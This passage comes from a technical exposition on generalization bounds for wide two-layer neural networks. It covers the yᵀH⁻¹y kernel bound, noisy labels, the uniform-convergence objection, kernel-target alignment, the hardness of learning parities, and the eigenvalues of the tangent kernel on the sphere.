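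The sum can also have infinitely many terms. One example is z·arctan(z/2), where z = β·x and β has length 1. Its power series contains only even powers, and the limits for its terms add up to 3.65, so about 2,700 examples bring the main term to 0.1. Arora and colleagues point out that an earlier theorem by Allen-Zhu, Li and Liang does not cover this function. That theorem multiplies the coefficient of each power z^p by the p-th power of a large constant, so the sum diverges.

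### Where the input dimension enters

The sample sizes so far do not include the input dimension d, which makes them look better than they are. On the unit sphere, β·x with β of length 1 is typically about 1/√d in size. In 1,000 dimensions, always predicting zero gives an average absolute error of about 0.025, so an error bound of 0.1 does not show that the network has learned anything.

For a fair comparison, we can rescale each target to have mean square 1. The mean square of β·x is 1/d, so a linear target needs α = √d, and the squared distance grows by a factor of d. For a power p, the mean square is roughly 1·3·5⋯(2p − 1)/d^p, so the squared distance grows in proportion to d^p. The table uses the theorem's constants with 100-dimensional inputs:

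| Target | Squared distance at most, α = 1 | Examples for a main term of 0.1, α = 1 | Examples after rescaling, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α(β·x) | 9 | 1,800 | 180,000 |
| α(β·x)² | 36 | 7,200 | 24 million |
| α(β·x)⁴ | 144 | 28,800 | 31 billion |

Some of the rescaled labels are larger than 1, which the theorem does not allow, so the last column indicates only the order of magnitude. Even so, the bound is weak for a rescaled fourth-degree target in 100 dimensions.

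### Tests on images

Arora and colleagues compared the main term with the test error of trained networks on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and MNIST. From each they took the first two classes, with 10,000 training images and 2,000 test images, scaled every image to length 1 and used labels of ±1. The network had 10,000 hidden units, and its initial weights had a standard deviation of 0.01. They trained only the first layer, using all the training images in every step, until the training loss converged.

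They then replaced a growing share of the training and test labels with uniformly random binary labels. The main term rose with the share of random labels, and its trend almost matched that of the test error, measured as either absolute error or classification error.

The theorem does not cover these runs because it requires κ to be at most of order λ_0δ/n. Since λ_0 cannot exceed 1/2, λ_0δ/n is less than 0.00005 with 10,000 examples, and the runs used a κ 200 times larger than that. The experiment therefore supports yᵀH⁻¹y as a measure of how hard a set of labels is to learn, even where nobody has proved the bound.

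### Random and noisy labels

When labels are entirely random, the main term is about 2 or more for any number of examples. Independent ±1 labels have an expected squared component of 1 along every eigenvector, so the expected value of yᵀH⁻¹y is Σ_i 1/λ_i. The n eigenvalues add up to n/2, so their average is 1/2. The average of their reciprocals is at least the reciprocal of their average, which is 2, so the sum of the reciprocals is at least 2n. Substituting 2n for yᵀH⁻¹y in the main term gives √(2 × 2n/n) = 2.

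The sum reaches this lower limit when all the eigenvalues are equal, as they are for orthogonal inputs. Similar inputs produce small eigenvalues and a much larger sum. For the pair of inputs 10° apart, random labels give an average of about 30, compared with the lower limit of 2n = 4.

A bound above 1 is the right answer for random labels, because no network can predict them. The trouble is that a small share of random labels has nearly the same effect. Suppose each label is a coin flip with probability q and otherwise equals the true label g(x_i), which is ±1. Write g for the list of true labels. The expected value of yᵀH⁻¹y is then

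(1 − q)² gᵀH⁻¹g + [1 − (1 − q)²] Σ_i 1/λ_i.

The sum in the second part is at least 2n, so the main term is typically at least 2√(1 − (1 − q)²). When q is 10%, meaning only one label in twenty is wrong, this lower limit is 0.87. It passes 1 when q reaches 13.4%. More data does not reduce it, because the squared distance grows in proportion to the number of examples.

The formula also explains why the main term had to rise in the image experiments, since flipping more labels shifts weight from gᵀH⁻¹g to the much larger sum.

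Even when labels are correct, small differences between the labels of similar inputs can loosen the bound, because yᵀH⁻¹y divides each squared component of y along an eigenvector of H by the corresponding eigenvalue. If two inputs are 1° apart, the smaller eigenvalue of their kernel matrix is 0.0029. Labels of 0.9 and 0.9 then give yᵀH⁻¹y = 1.6, while labels of 1 and 0.8 give 8.6. For labels of ±1, yᵀH⁻¹y can be as large as n/λ_min. The bound also depends on λ_min through the required width, the training time and the logarithm.

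Much of this cost comes from fitting the labels exactly. After k steps, the squared distance is only

Σ_i [1 − (1 − ηλ_i)^k]² (v_i·y)²/λ_i,

in which directions with small eigenvalues have hardly contributed yet. Take again the inputs 10° apart with labels 1 and 0. Fitting them exactly requires a squared distance of 14.8. After the 46 steps that fit their average, the squared distance is only 0.8. If the difference between the labels is noise, stopping there is the better choice, but the theorem requires training to continue. Li and colleagues review the error rates of methods that stop early or penalise the kernel norm when labels are noisy.

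### How image labels lie along the eigenvectors

Real labels are far from the worst case. Marreddy and Liu measured the squared projections (v_i·y)² for photographs, handwritten digits, house numbers and pictures of clothing, and found that they are proportional to λ_i² outside the top few eigenvalues. The pattern held for both fully connected and convolutional networks and persisted throughout training.

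All of these networks had at least five hidden layers, so their kernels differ from K. To avoid numerical errors in tiny eigenvalues, Marreddy and Liu also computed the eigenvectors on batches of only 100 images and averaged over the batches. The measurements do not show whether the same law holds for a kernel matrix of 10,000 images.

To explain the pattern, they extend their result for two inputs a small angle θ apart to larger samples, where such a pair still produces an eigenvector close to the difference between the two examples. For a smooth target, the squared projection on this eigenvector is at most of order θ², the same order as the squared eigenvalue. This is only an upper bound, and the projection is exactly zero when there are two inputs with equal labels. The argument therefore explains why the projections are small, but not why they follow λ_i² so closely.

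Marreddy and Liu then substitute the law into Arora and colleagues' bound. If (v_i·y)² = cλ_i² for every i, then yᵀH⁻¹y = c Σ_i λ_i, and they conclude that the test loss is at most of order (Σ_i λ_i)/n. For the two-layer kernel, however, Σ_i λ_i = n/2, so the bound, taken literally, stays constant as n grows.

Two corrections are necessary. The derivation drops the square root in the original bound, and it treats c as a constant although c depends on n. For labels of ±1, the squared projections must add up to n, so c = n/Σ_i λ_i². Restoring the root gives

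√(2 × c × (n/2)/n) = √c = √(n/Σ_i λ_i²).

Since λ_j is roughly nμ_j, this is about 1/√(n Σ_j μ_j²), which falls as 1/√n. For inputs spread uniformly over a high-dimensional sphere, Σ_j μ_j² is about 1/(16d), so the main term is 4√(d/n). It falls to 0.1 at 1,600 examples per input dimension.

One remaining weakness is that the measured law does not hold for the largest eigenvalues, which contribute most to Σ_i λ_i². If the labels have smaller components along the top eigenvectors than the law predicts, c is larger and the bound is higher, though it still falls as 1/√n.

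### The uniform-convergence objection

Rademacher complexity bounds the gap between training and test error for all functions in a class at once, a property called uniform convergence. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argued in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that such bounds can fail even if the class contains only functions that training produces.

They first trained deep ReLU networks on increasingly large samples of n MNIST images, using a batch size of 1. The test error fell as n^(−0.43), but the distance from the starting weights grew at least as fast as n^0.4. Two published bounds, which multiply norms across layers, increased as n^0.68. With a batch size of 32, the bounds fell, but only as n^(−0.23), an exponent about half the size of the test error's.

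The problem was milder for a network with a single hidden layer of 50,000 units. A norm-based bound for two-layer networks was almost flat, falling at best as n^(−0.066), while the test error fell as n^(−0.35).

The distance still grew, roughly as n^0.35, when training used squared error. If √(yᵀH⁻¹y) grew at that rate, the main term in Arora and colleagues' bound would fall as n^(−0.15), so ten times as much data would reduce it by only 29%. The test error in the same experiment fell as n^(−0.38), which is a 58% reduction for the same increase in data.

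Nagarajan and Kolter also proved the failure for a linear classifier they constructed. Each input has a few coordinates that carry a signal, 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. A much larger number of coordinates, D, carry Gaussian noise with an expected squared length of 32. They train the classifier from zero weights, taking one gradient step of size 1 on every example.

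For any input, the signal contributes 4 in favour of the correct label. On a training example, the classifier has also memorised the noise, which contributes about 32 more. On a new example, the noise is unrelated to the memorised noise, and its contribution has mean zero and standard deviation 32√(n/D). If D is 1,000 times n, this standard deviation is about 1, so the noise outweighs the signal in only about one case in 25,000.

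If we reverse the noise in every training example but keep the signal and the label, the contributions become 4 and about −32, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The reversed sample is as likely as the original because the noise is symmetric. A uniform-convergence bound must hold for nearly all samples and every classifier in the class, so it must cover this classifier on the reversed sample, where its error is 100% although its true error is close to zero. The bound is therefore close to 1, and restricting the class further does not help.

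A two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units behaved the same way. It was trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1. The test error fell as n^(−0.5), but the network misclassified every training point when it was moved to the other sphere and its label was changed accordingly.

Their argument concerns bounds on the gap in both directions, whereas Arora and colleagues only need to limit how far the test error exceeds the training error. This difference does not exempt their bound from the objection, because Rademacher complexity limits both directions equally. Wherever the objection applies, the main term must be large, so yᵀH⁻¹y grows in proportion to n.

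It grows that way in the linear example because u has length 1/√n, so the signal weakens as the sample grows. If u stayed fixed, the signal's contribution would be 4n‖u‖². Once n exceeded 8/‖u‖², this would outweigh the memorised noise, and the classifier would get the reversed examples right. Likewise, for a fixed target with a finite kernel norm and correct labels, yᵀH⁻¹y stays bounded and the main term goes to zero. Nagarajan and Kolter did not intend the linear example as a model of wide networks in the kernel regime, although they conjecture that the weights of such networks also combine a simple rule with memorised noise.

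*Exact Gap between Generalization Error and Uniform Convergence in Random Feature Models* (Yang, Bai and Mei, 2021) calculates the gap between the uniform-convergence bound and the true error in a related model, a network with fixed random hidden weights and trained output weights, fitted to a linear target as n and d grow together. With correct labels and a very wide network, the norm needed to fit the data stays bounded. The bound then falls as (n/d)^(−1/2), while the true squared error falls as (n/d)^(−2), so ten times as much data reduces the bound by a factor of about 3 and the error by a factor of 100. The bound correctly predicts that the network learns, but greatly overestimates how many examples it needs.

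The objection applies in full when the labels are noisy. The squared norm grows as n/d and the bound as (n/d)^(1/2), while the error above the unavoidable noise falls as d/n. The bound can increase because squared error has no upper limit. With a capped loss like the one in Arora and colleagues' theorem, the main term would level off, as it does for random labels.

One proposed remedy is to consider only the functions in the class that fit the training data exactly, which excludes pairing a good classifier with a sample it gets wrong. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) examines a linear regression problem in which the smallest weight vector that fits noisy data predicts as well as possible in the limit. Bounds based on the norm alone cannot show any learning in this problem, but a bound restricted to exact fits proves that the predictor succeeds. *Uniform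 Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) extends the proof to general high-dimensional linear regression with Gaussian inputs.

Gradient features are not Gaussian, because they are all functions of the same d input coordinates. In Yang and colleagues' model, whose features depend on the input in a similar way, the restricted bound no longer increases with n/d when the labels are noisy, but it stays a constant amount above the noise level however many examples there are.

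## Correlation between the target and the gradient features

Computing yᵀH⁻¹y means dividing by the smallest eigenvalues of the kernel matrix, which are also the hardest to estimate. A simpler measure multiplies by the kernel instead of inverting it. Write E for the average over random inputs, and let x and x' be two independent inputs. The alignment of a target g with the kernel is

A = E[g(x)K(x,x')g(x')].

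The quantity yᵀHy/n², computed on a training sample, estimates the alignment between the target and the kernel. This alignment is high when pairs of inputs with a large kernel value tend to have the same label.

### Alignment as the first gradient

Since K(x,x') is the inner product of φ(x) and φ(x'), and the two inputs are independent, the average splits into two identical factors:

A = E[g(x)φ(x)]·E[g(x')φ(x')] = ‖E[gφ]‖².

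The vector E[gφ] lists the correlation of the target with each gradient feature, and A is the sum of the squares of these correlations.

The same vector determines the first training step. If the loss is half the mean squared error, its gradient with respect to the weights is E[(f(x) − g(x))φ(x)]. When the network's output starts at zero, this is −E[g(x)φ(x)], so the alignment is the squared length of the first gradient, and if the alignment is zero, the first step leaves the weights unchanged.

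Mercer's formula gives the alignment as A = Σ_j μ_j c_j², where μ_j is the kernel's jth eigenvalue and c_j is the target's coefficient on the jth eigenfunction. The squared kernel norm, Σ_j c_j²/μ_j, divides by the eigenvalues instead of multiplying by them. For inputs spread uniformly over the sphere, a linear target with mean square 1 has an alignment of 1/(4d), or 0.0025 in 100 dimensions. This is the highest alignment possible for a target with mean square 1, because 1/(4d) is the largest eigenvalue.

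### Kernel-target alignment

The idea is older than the tangent kernel. Cristianini, Elisseeff and colleagues (2001), in *On Kernel-Target Alignment*, compared a kernel matrix H with the matrix yyᵀ, whose entry for two examples is +1 if their labels agree and −1 if they differ. Their kernel-target alignment is the cosine of the angle between these two matrices, treated as long vectors:

yᵀHy / (n√(Σ_i λ_i²)).

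This is the alignment divided by the size of the kernel, so doubling the kernel does not change it. It reaches 1 only if K(x,x') is proportional to g(x)g(x'), which means the kernel already encodes the target. In the two-point example with inputs 60° apart, it is 0.89 for equal labels and 0.45 for opposite labels. At 10°, the values are 0.999 and 0.04.

Cristianini and colleagues proved that the alignment on a random sample of size n typically lies within order 1/√n of a fixed number, so one can use it to choose or adjust a kernel before training. They tested this on breast-cancer data by reweighting the eigenvectors of a linear kernel to match the known labels. With half of the labels known, the alignment on the other half rose from 0.084 to 0.181. With only a fifth known, it rose from 0.072 to 0.273 on the labelled examples but fell from 0.081 to 0.034 on the rest, which shows that optimizing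 alignment can overfit.

They also bounded the error of a classifier that predicts the sign of E[g(x')K(x,x')]. This is the sign of the function that the expanded model computes after one gradient step from zero output. Apart from sampling terms, the classifier's error rate is at most 1 minus the kernel-target alignment.

For a wide two-layer network, that bound is very loose. In 100 dimensions, the kernel-target alignment cannot exceed about 0.1, so the bound never falls below 0.9. But if the target is the sign of β·x, the classifier makes no errors, because the only odd part of the kernel is its linear term and E[g(x')K(x,x')] is therefore a positive multiple of β·x.

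Unbalanced labels can make kernel-target alignment misleadingly high. If 90% of the labels are +1, a constant kernel has an alignment of 0.64, although it gives every pair of inputs the same value. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (2012) avoids this by subtracting the average feature vector before measuring the alignment, and proves a similar 1/√n concentration result for the centred version.

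### Low alignment means a large kernel norm

Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, showed that alignment limits the kernel norm from below. Suppose a weight vector w represents the target, so that g(x) = w·φ(x). Multiplying both sides by g(x) and averaging gives

E[g²] = w·E[gφ].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, an inner product is at most the product of the two lengths, so E[g²] ≤ ‖w‖√A. This holds for the smallest such w, whose length is the kernel norm ‖g‖. Therefore

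‖g‖² ≥ (E[g²])²/A.

For a target with values ±1, the right-hand side is 1/A. Expanding the target in eigenfunctions gives the same result, because (Σ_j c_j²)² is at most Σ_j c_j²/μ_j times Σ_j μ_j c_j². The two sides are equal when the target is a combination of eigenfunctions that share one eigenvalue. For example, the linear target β·x, with β of length 1, has mean square 1/d and alignment 1/(4d²), so the right-hand side equals its squared norm, 4.

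Parities show how quickly the norm can grow. A parity is the product of some of the input's bits, each +1 or −1. When the inputs are random bits scaled to length 1, every parity is an eigenfunction of the kernel, so its squared norm is exactly 1/A. The table gives the values for 128 bits. The last column is 200 times the squared norm, which is the number of examples needed to bring the main term of Arora and colleagues' bound down to 0.1.

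| Target | Alignment | Squared kernel norm | Examples for a main term of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of 2 bits | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 51,000 | 10 million |
| Product of 4 bits | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 400 million | 80 billion |
| Product of 6 bits | 2.2 × 10⁻¹² | 450 billion | 90 trillion |

Without biases, the product of three, five or seven bits has an alignment of exactly zero and an infinite norm, as does every other component of odd degree 3 or higher.

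A target can have high alignment and still have a large norm. For example, if a kernel has eigenvalues 0.5 and 0.01 and the target has squared coefficients 0.9 and 0.1, the alignment is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.451. This gives a lower bound of 2.2 on the squared norm, but the squared norm is 0.9/0.5 + 0.1/0.01 = 11.8. If the second eigenvalue were 0.0001, the lower bound would still be 2.2, but the squared norm would be about 1,002.

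The sign of β·x has an alignment of about 1/(2πd), or 64% of the highest possible value, but its kernel norm is infinite because it has components of odd degree 3 and above.

This is because small eigenvalues contribute almost nothing to the alignment but can dominate the norm. High alignment therefore means that the kernel can learn a large part of the target quickly (90% of the mean square in the example with two eigenvalues), but it doesn't show how hard the rest is to learn. *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) similarly calls kernel alignment an aggregate measure and instead tracks how much of the target lies in each group of eigenfunctions.

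Alignment at the start of training can still rank tasks by difficulty. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues relabelled the CIFAR-10 images with the signs of the eigenfunctions of a network's initial tangent kernel, one eigenfunction at a time. The alignment of an eigenfunction equals its eigenvalue. As the eigenvalue decreased, accuracy on held-out images fell for both the networks and their expanded models. The networks also took longer to fit the labels, and their weights moved further. The three networks ranged in size from one with two hidden layers of 100 units to ResNet18, a standard convolutional network.

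The ranking by alignment did not predict whether the expanded models or the networks would do better. The expanded models did better on these eigenfunction tasks, but the networks did better on a set of linear targets also ranked by alignment.

### What training from zero output requires

A large kernel norm makes a target hard for the expanded model to learn, but the actual network can change its features, so it might learn a target that hardly correlates with its initial features. However, Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) proved in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* that some initial correlation is necessary if the network's output starts at zero.

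To allow for errors in the gradient, the analysis lets gradient descent use any vector within a distance τ of the true gradient of the expected loss at each step. Training counts as successful only if it works for every choice of these vectors. The loss is half the squared error and the labels are ±1, so always predicting zero gives a loss of 0.5. A predictor with a loss of 0.5 − γ has an edge of γ. Let C be a number such that ‖φ(x)‖² + f(x)² ≤ C² for all inputs and weights.

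The theorem states that if training from zero output achieves any loss below 0.5, then some linear function of the initial gradient features has an edge of at least

τ²/(2C²).

The first half of the proof shows that A is at least τ². If A were smaller, the first gradient would be shorter than τ, and the zero vector would be an allowed estimate of it. Using that estimate would leave the weights unchanged, so the true gradient would stay the same and the zero vector would be allowed at every later step. The final loss would then be 0.5, so training would have failed.

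The second half turns this alignment into an edge. Take the predictor h(x) = w·φ(x), where w has length ℓ and points in the direction of E[gφ]. Expanding the square gives its loss as

0.5 − ℓ√A + E[h²]/2.

Since |h(x)| is at most ℓC, the last term is at most ℓ²C²/2. Setting ℓ = √A/C² gives an edge of at least A/(2C²), which is at least τ²/(2C²).

The argument does not require the features to stay fixed after the first step, or the network to be wide or have only two layers. For the two-layer network with fixed output weights, ‖φ(x)‖² is about 1/2 at the start, so the second half of the proof gives an edge of at least A.

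Pairing each unit with another that has the same initial weights and the opposite output sign makes the initial output zero. The paired units cancel at first, then their weights diverge during training. A small non-zero initial output is also harmless if it changes the loss by less than the edge in the theorem.

The guaranteed edge is small. An average over n examples estimates the gradient to within roughly C/√n, and substituting this for τ gives an edge of about 1/(2n). For 10,000 examples, that is 0.00005 out of a possible 0.5.

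Converting τ into a sample size can also greatly overestimate the number of examples a network needs. To learn the product of four bits out of 128, the theorem requires τ to be at most √A = 0.00005. A sample average reaches this accuracy with about 200 million examples. But *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) cites a result that a two-layer network can learn a product of k bits out of d from about d^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors, which is about 2 million for four bits out of 128. The estimates differ because the theorem allows an error that exactly cancels the gradient, while random sampling errors spread over all the weights and rarely cancel it.

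### Biased sparse parities

In earlier proofs that networks outperform kernels, the kernel still had a sizeable advantage over random guessing. Malach and colleagues constructed a problem in which the kernel has almost no such advantage, but gradient descent reaches zero error in one step.

Each input has 128 bits, each ±1, and the label is the product of seven of them. The learner has to identify which seven. If all bits were fair coin flips, no single bit would correlate with the label, so in a fraction s of the inputs each bit is +1 with probability 75%, which gives it a mean of 1/2.

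The correlation between the label and a bit is the average of their product. If the bit is one of the seven relevant bits, multiplying it by the label cancels it and leaves the product of the other six, whose average is s × (1/2)⁶ = s/64. Otherwise, the product contains eight bits and its average is s × (1/2)⁸ = s/256. The relevant bits therefore have four times the correlation of the others.

The network has a vector w of 128 trainable weights, one per bit. While all the weights are close to zero, the output is approximately 2w·x. Once some weights reach 3/128, the output becomes the product of the corresponding bits.

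Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one step of size 1/s. The gradient features are 2x, so the weights of the relevant bits move to 2/64 = 4/128 and the others to 2/256 = 1/128. With a gradient accuracy of τ = s/128, each weight can be wrong by at most 1/128. The relevant weights therefore end up between 3/128 and 5/128, and the others between 0 and 2/128. The network multiplies exactly the seven relevant bits, and its loss is zero.

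The tangent kernel at initialization can represent only linear functions of the bits. When s is 0.1, the best of these has an edge of 7.8 × 10⁻⁶, so its loss is 0.499992. The edge that the theorem guarantees is even smaller, at most 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Other kernels are limited too. There are 94.5 billion ways to choose seven bits out of 128, and for any kernel with p features, at least one choice gives an edge of at most s/2 + p/(2 × 94.5 billion). The second term is negligible for any kernel of practical size, so the edge for that choice is small when s is small.

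Malach and colleagues leave open whether the guaranteed edge could be of order τ instead of τ². In the smallest version of the example, with two bits that are both in the parity, the exact edge of the linear kernel is s²/(4 + s). Since τ is s/4, this edge is of order τ², so no guarantee of a larger order is possible.

This network is artificial because most of its weights are fixed and only multiply the selected bits. The authors also trained an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with 128 hidden units on the 128-bit problem, using Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. When some of the inputs were biased, the network learned the parity, although no kernel with as many features as its tangent kernel could get a loss much below 0.5. Gradient descent can find the relevant bits through their weak linear correlations and then combine them non-linearly, while a kernel method can only add up the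 features it started with.

### Starting from a non-zero output

If the initial output f_0 is not zero, the first gradient of the squared loss is

E[f_0φ] − E[gφ].

The first term does not involve the labels, so it can move the weights even if the alignment is zero, and the new features may then correlate with the target. The theorem fails because the zero vector is no longer an allowed estimate of the gradient.

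Malach and colleagues demonstrate this with inputs that reveal which bits determine the label. The label is again a product of unknown bits, now two or more of them, and most inputs are uniformly random. The remaining fraction s are all the same input, which has +1 in every bit that belongs to the product and −1 in every other bit. Its label is +1 or −1 with equal probability.

No bit correlates with the label, so a linear kernel has an edge of zero. But the bits in the product average s, and the others average −s. If the network's output starts at −1, it is too low by 1 on average, and the first step raises each weight by an amount that depends on the average of its bit. After this step, the constructed network multiplies the right bits. Its loss is s, which comes entirely from the examples with coin-flip labels.

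No kernel chosen in advance can do this for every product. With 128 bits and a million features, the kernel's edge is at most 1.5 × 10⁻³³ on at least one product.

A kernel can regain an edge if its choice may depend on the inputs, though not on the labels. For this, train the network on the same inputs with every label replaced by zero. In T steps, the weights follow a path of T + 1 points that depends only on the inputs. Malach and colleagues average the tangent kernels at these points, counting the network's own output at each point as an extra feature. If training on the true labels gives the network an edge of γ, the averaged kernel has an edge of at least

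min(γ, τ²/(2C²))/(T + 1).

The published theorem divides only γ by T + 1, but the proof requires dividing both terms by this factor, because the target might correlate with the features at only one point on the path.

The argument repeats the earlier one at each step. While the alignment at the current point is below τ², the labels change the gradient by less than τ, so an allowed gradient estimate can omit them and training can stay on the path. If training stays on the path to the end, the trained network belongs to the last kernel's function space, so that kernel has the network's edge. Otherwise, the alignment must have reached τ² somewhere along the path.

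### Initial alignment of single units

Gradient errors chosen to cancel the gradient are a harsh assumption. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, replaced them with random Gaussian noise. They define the initial alignment of a unit as

E_w[(E[g(x)σ(w·x + b)])²],

where E_w is the average over the random starting weights w and bias b. It measures how strongly the unit's output correlates with the target before training. For a whole network, they take the largest value over all its units.

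This quantity is closely related to A. Its square expands to E[g(x)g(x')k(x,x')] for independent inputs x and x', where k is the average of σ(w·x + b)σ(w·x' + b) over the random weights. Apart from the bias, k is the term that training the output weights adds to the tangent kernel. The initial alignment of a hidden unit is therefore the alignment of the target with the output-weight features alone.

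Their theorem concerns sequences of targets on more and more input bits. A quantity is negligible if it falls faster than every power of 1/d. If the initial alignment is negligible, so is the correlation between the trained network and the target, under these conditions:

- The inputs are d independent fair bits and the target has values ±1.
- The activation σ in the definition is expressive, which means that its expansion in Hermite polynomials never has two zero coefficients in a row. ReLU qualifies, but polynomials do not.
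- The network is fully connected, with independent, identically distributed starting weights, and its size is at most polynomial in d. It can have any depth and any activation.
- Gradient descent clips large gradient entries, adds Gaussian noise and runs for at most a polynomial number of steps.
- The network receives irrelevant bits in addition to the original d, for a total of N = d^(1+ε) with some ε > 0.

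The first step of the proof is to write the target as a weighted sum of parities, which are products of input bits. The target's initial alignment is then the sum of the parities' initial alignments, each multiplied by its squared coefficient. For an expressive activation, a parity of k bits has an initial alignment of at least order d^(−(k+1)), which is small but not negligible. A target with negligible initial alignment can therefore have only negligible coefficients on parities of few bits.

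Shuffling all N input bits at random, including the extra ones, turns the target into a similar function of different bits. Two such versions can correlate only if some of their products use the same bits. When d = 100 and N = 10,000, the chance that a random shuffle keeps a given product of seven bits within the original 100 positions is 8 × 10⁻¹⁵. Almost all versions of the target are therefore nearly uncorrelated.

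A fully connected network with identically distributed weights treats all input orderings alike, so if it could learn the target under one ordering, it could learn it under all of them. Abbe and Sandon had already ruled this out by proving that noisy gradient descent cannot learn a large family of nearly uncorrelated functions in polynomial time.

The result also has a quantitative version. If the initial alignment is of order d^(−c), the final correlation is at most of order d^(−ε(c−1)/(4(1+ε))), multiplied by a factor that grows with the number of steps and shrinks with the noise. With ε = 1 and c = 9, the first factor falls only as 1/d, and the second may grow faster than d.

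Abbe and colleagues (2022) also trained a two-layer ReLU network on three functions of 100 bits: the majority vote, a product of three bits, and a more complicated function of nine bits. The last two had about a twentieth of the majority vote's initial alignment, and the network learned neither well in 100 passes. The theorem does not explain this failure, since the initial alignment of a three-bit product is not negligible and longer training or more data can succeed. For a convolutional network on pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, a large difference in initial alignment also accompanied a large difference in accuracy.

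### The product of all bits

The proof fails for the product of all d bits because shuffling the bits leaves the product unchanged, so there is only one version of the target rather than a family of uncorrelated functions. The irrelevant bits in the theorem can also affect whether a network learns the target. Abbe and colleagues (2022) mention a network with cosine activation and starting weights of ±1 that learns the product of all d bits but fails when d irrelevant bits are added to the input. They conjecture that the full product is also hard to learn when its initial alignment is small.

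Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved this for two-layer ReLU networks with Gaussian starting weights in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*. They calculate how strongly the product of k bits correlates with whether a unit is active. The average squared correlation over random weights is the alignment of the product with the kernel (π − θ)/(2π), the probability that a random unit is active on both inputs. This average is small because, when the kernel is expanded in powers of x·x', only powers of k and above contribute. Lower powers never contain k different bits, so their contributions average to zero. The average squared correlation is less than 6 exp(−k/4), which is about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ for 100 bits.

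Gradients this small are lost in the noise of the training steps, so the weights follow little more than a random walk. Shoshani and Shamir proved this for the correlation loss, −g(x)f(x), with all weights trained. Making any progress then takes a number of steps exponential in k. The constants are large enough that, for 1,000 units, 10,000 steps and noise of standard deviation 1 on inputs of 2,000 bits, the theorem applies only to products of more than about 1,800 bits. In practice, training fails on products of far fewer bits.

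Abbe and colleagues (2024) obtained a more general result by comparing the gradient on the true labels with the gradient on random labels. Subtracting one from the other removes the part that depends only on the inputs. For the squared and correlation losses, the difference is −E[gφ], so its average squared length is the alignment A, averaged over the starting weights.

For the correlation loss, random labels give an average gradient of zero, so a network trained on them moves only with the noise. The true labels shift each step by about √A. If the noise has standard deviation ν, such a shift changes the distribution of the next weights by at most √A/(2ν). Adding up T steps shows that the accuracy is at most

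1/2 + T√A/(2ν).

If A is 10⁻¹⁶ and ν is 0.001, the accuracy after 10,000 steps is at most 55%. The theorem covers any distribution of inputs and any network whose output is a weighted sum of its last hidden units, without irrelevant bits. However, it requires the alignment to stay below A after adding Gaussian noise to the starting weights, where the noise is the size that accumulates during training.

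The same work shows that a standard network can learn the product of all bits efficiently with a suitable initialization. If the first-layer weights start at ±1 instead of Gaussian values, a two-layer ReLU network with order d⁴ hidden units learns it perfectly in one step of gradient descent on the output weights. With ±1 weights, w·x gives the number of negative products w_i x_i, which determines the product of all the x_i up to a sign that depends only on w. Each unit's correlation with the target therefore shrinks only polynomially in d. With Gaussian weights, the terms w_i x_i have different sizes, so w·x no longer gives this count.

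The effect is sensitive to changes in the ±1 weights. The paper proves that learning survives Gaussian perturbations of these weights with a standard deviation of order 1/d, but that a sufficiently large constant standard deviation makes the alignment exponentially small. In its experiments with 50 bits and a network with three hidden layers, some learning occurred at standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2, but not for larger inputs. Setting some of the ±1 weights to zero, or drawing them from −2, −1, 1 and 2, also prevented learning.

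The accuracy limit holds only for the correlation loss. The gradient of this loss does not contain the network's output, so the weights cannot learn from the inputs alone, as they can with the squared loss when the relevant bits can be identified from the inputs. For the hinge loss, which is common in classification, Abbe and colleagues (2024) trained a single unit on random labels for a few steps and found that the alignment did not increase, but they have not proved that this holds in general.

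## How fast the kernel's eigenvalues decay

The alignment multiplies the target's squared coefficients by the kernel's eigenvalues, and the kernel norm divides those coefficients by the eigenvalues. Whether the kernel can learn a target from few examples therefore depends on how quickly the eigenvalues shrink. For inputs distributed uniformly on the unit sphere in d dimensions, the eigenfunctions and eigenvalues have exact formulas.

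### Spherical harmonics and a one-dimensional integral

On the circle (d = 2), the eigenfunctions are cos kφ and sin kφ. In higher dimensions, they are spherical harmonics, which are polynomials in the input coordinates. Their degree k is the analogue of frequency. Constants have degree 0 and linear functions β·x have degree 1. The product of two coordinates and the difference of their squares both have degree 2.

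The kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs, so rotating both inputs leaves it unchanged. The kernel operator therefore commutes with rotations, which implies that the spherical harmonics are its eigenfunctions and that all harmonics of degree k share the same eigenvalue, μ(k).

To find μ(k), it is enough to apply the operator to one harmonic and read off the result at one point. The simplest choice is P_k(z·x), which depends only on the inner product of x with a fixed point z. Here P_k is the Legendre polynomial of degree k for dimension d, scaled so that P_k(1) = 1. At x = z, the operator returns

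μ(k) = E[K(t)P_k(t)],

where t = z·x' for a random input x', and K(t) is the kernel written as a function of the inner product. The density of t is proportional to (1 − t²)^((d−3)/2), so an average over the whole sphere becomes an integral over one variable. For k = 1, P_1(t) = t. The only odd part of the kernel is t/4, so the integral is E[t²]/4 = 1/(4d), the eigenvalue of linear functions used in earlier sections.

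Basri, Jacobs and colleagues (2019), in *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies*, worked out the integral on the circle. With the operator defined as an average over inputs, their formulas give

- μ(0) = 1/π² and μ(1) = 1/8,
- μ(k) = (k² + 1)/(π²(k² − 1)²) for even k from 2 upwards,
- μ(k) = 0 for odd k from 3 upwards.

The even eigenvalues fall roughly as 1/k². Bietti and Mairal proved that in d dimensions they fall as k^(−d).

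This rate is in terms of the degree, but many harmonics share each degree. Their number is

N(k) = ((2k + d − 2)/k) × C(k + d − 3, d − 2),

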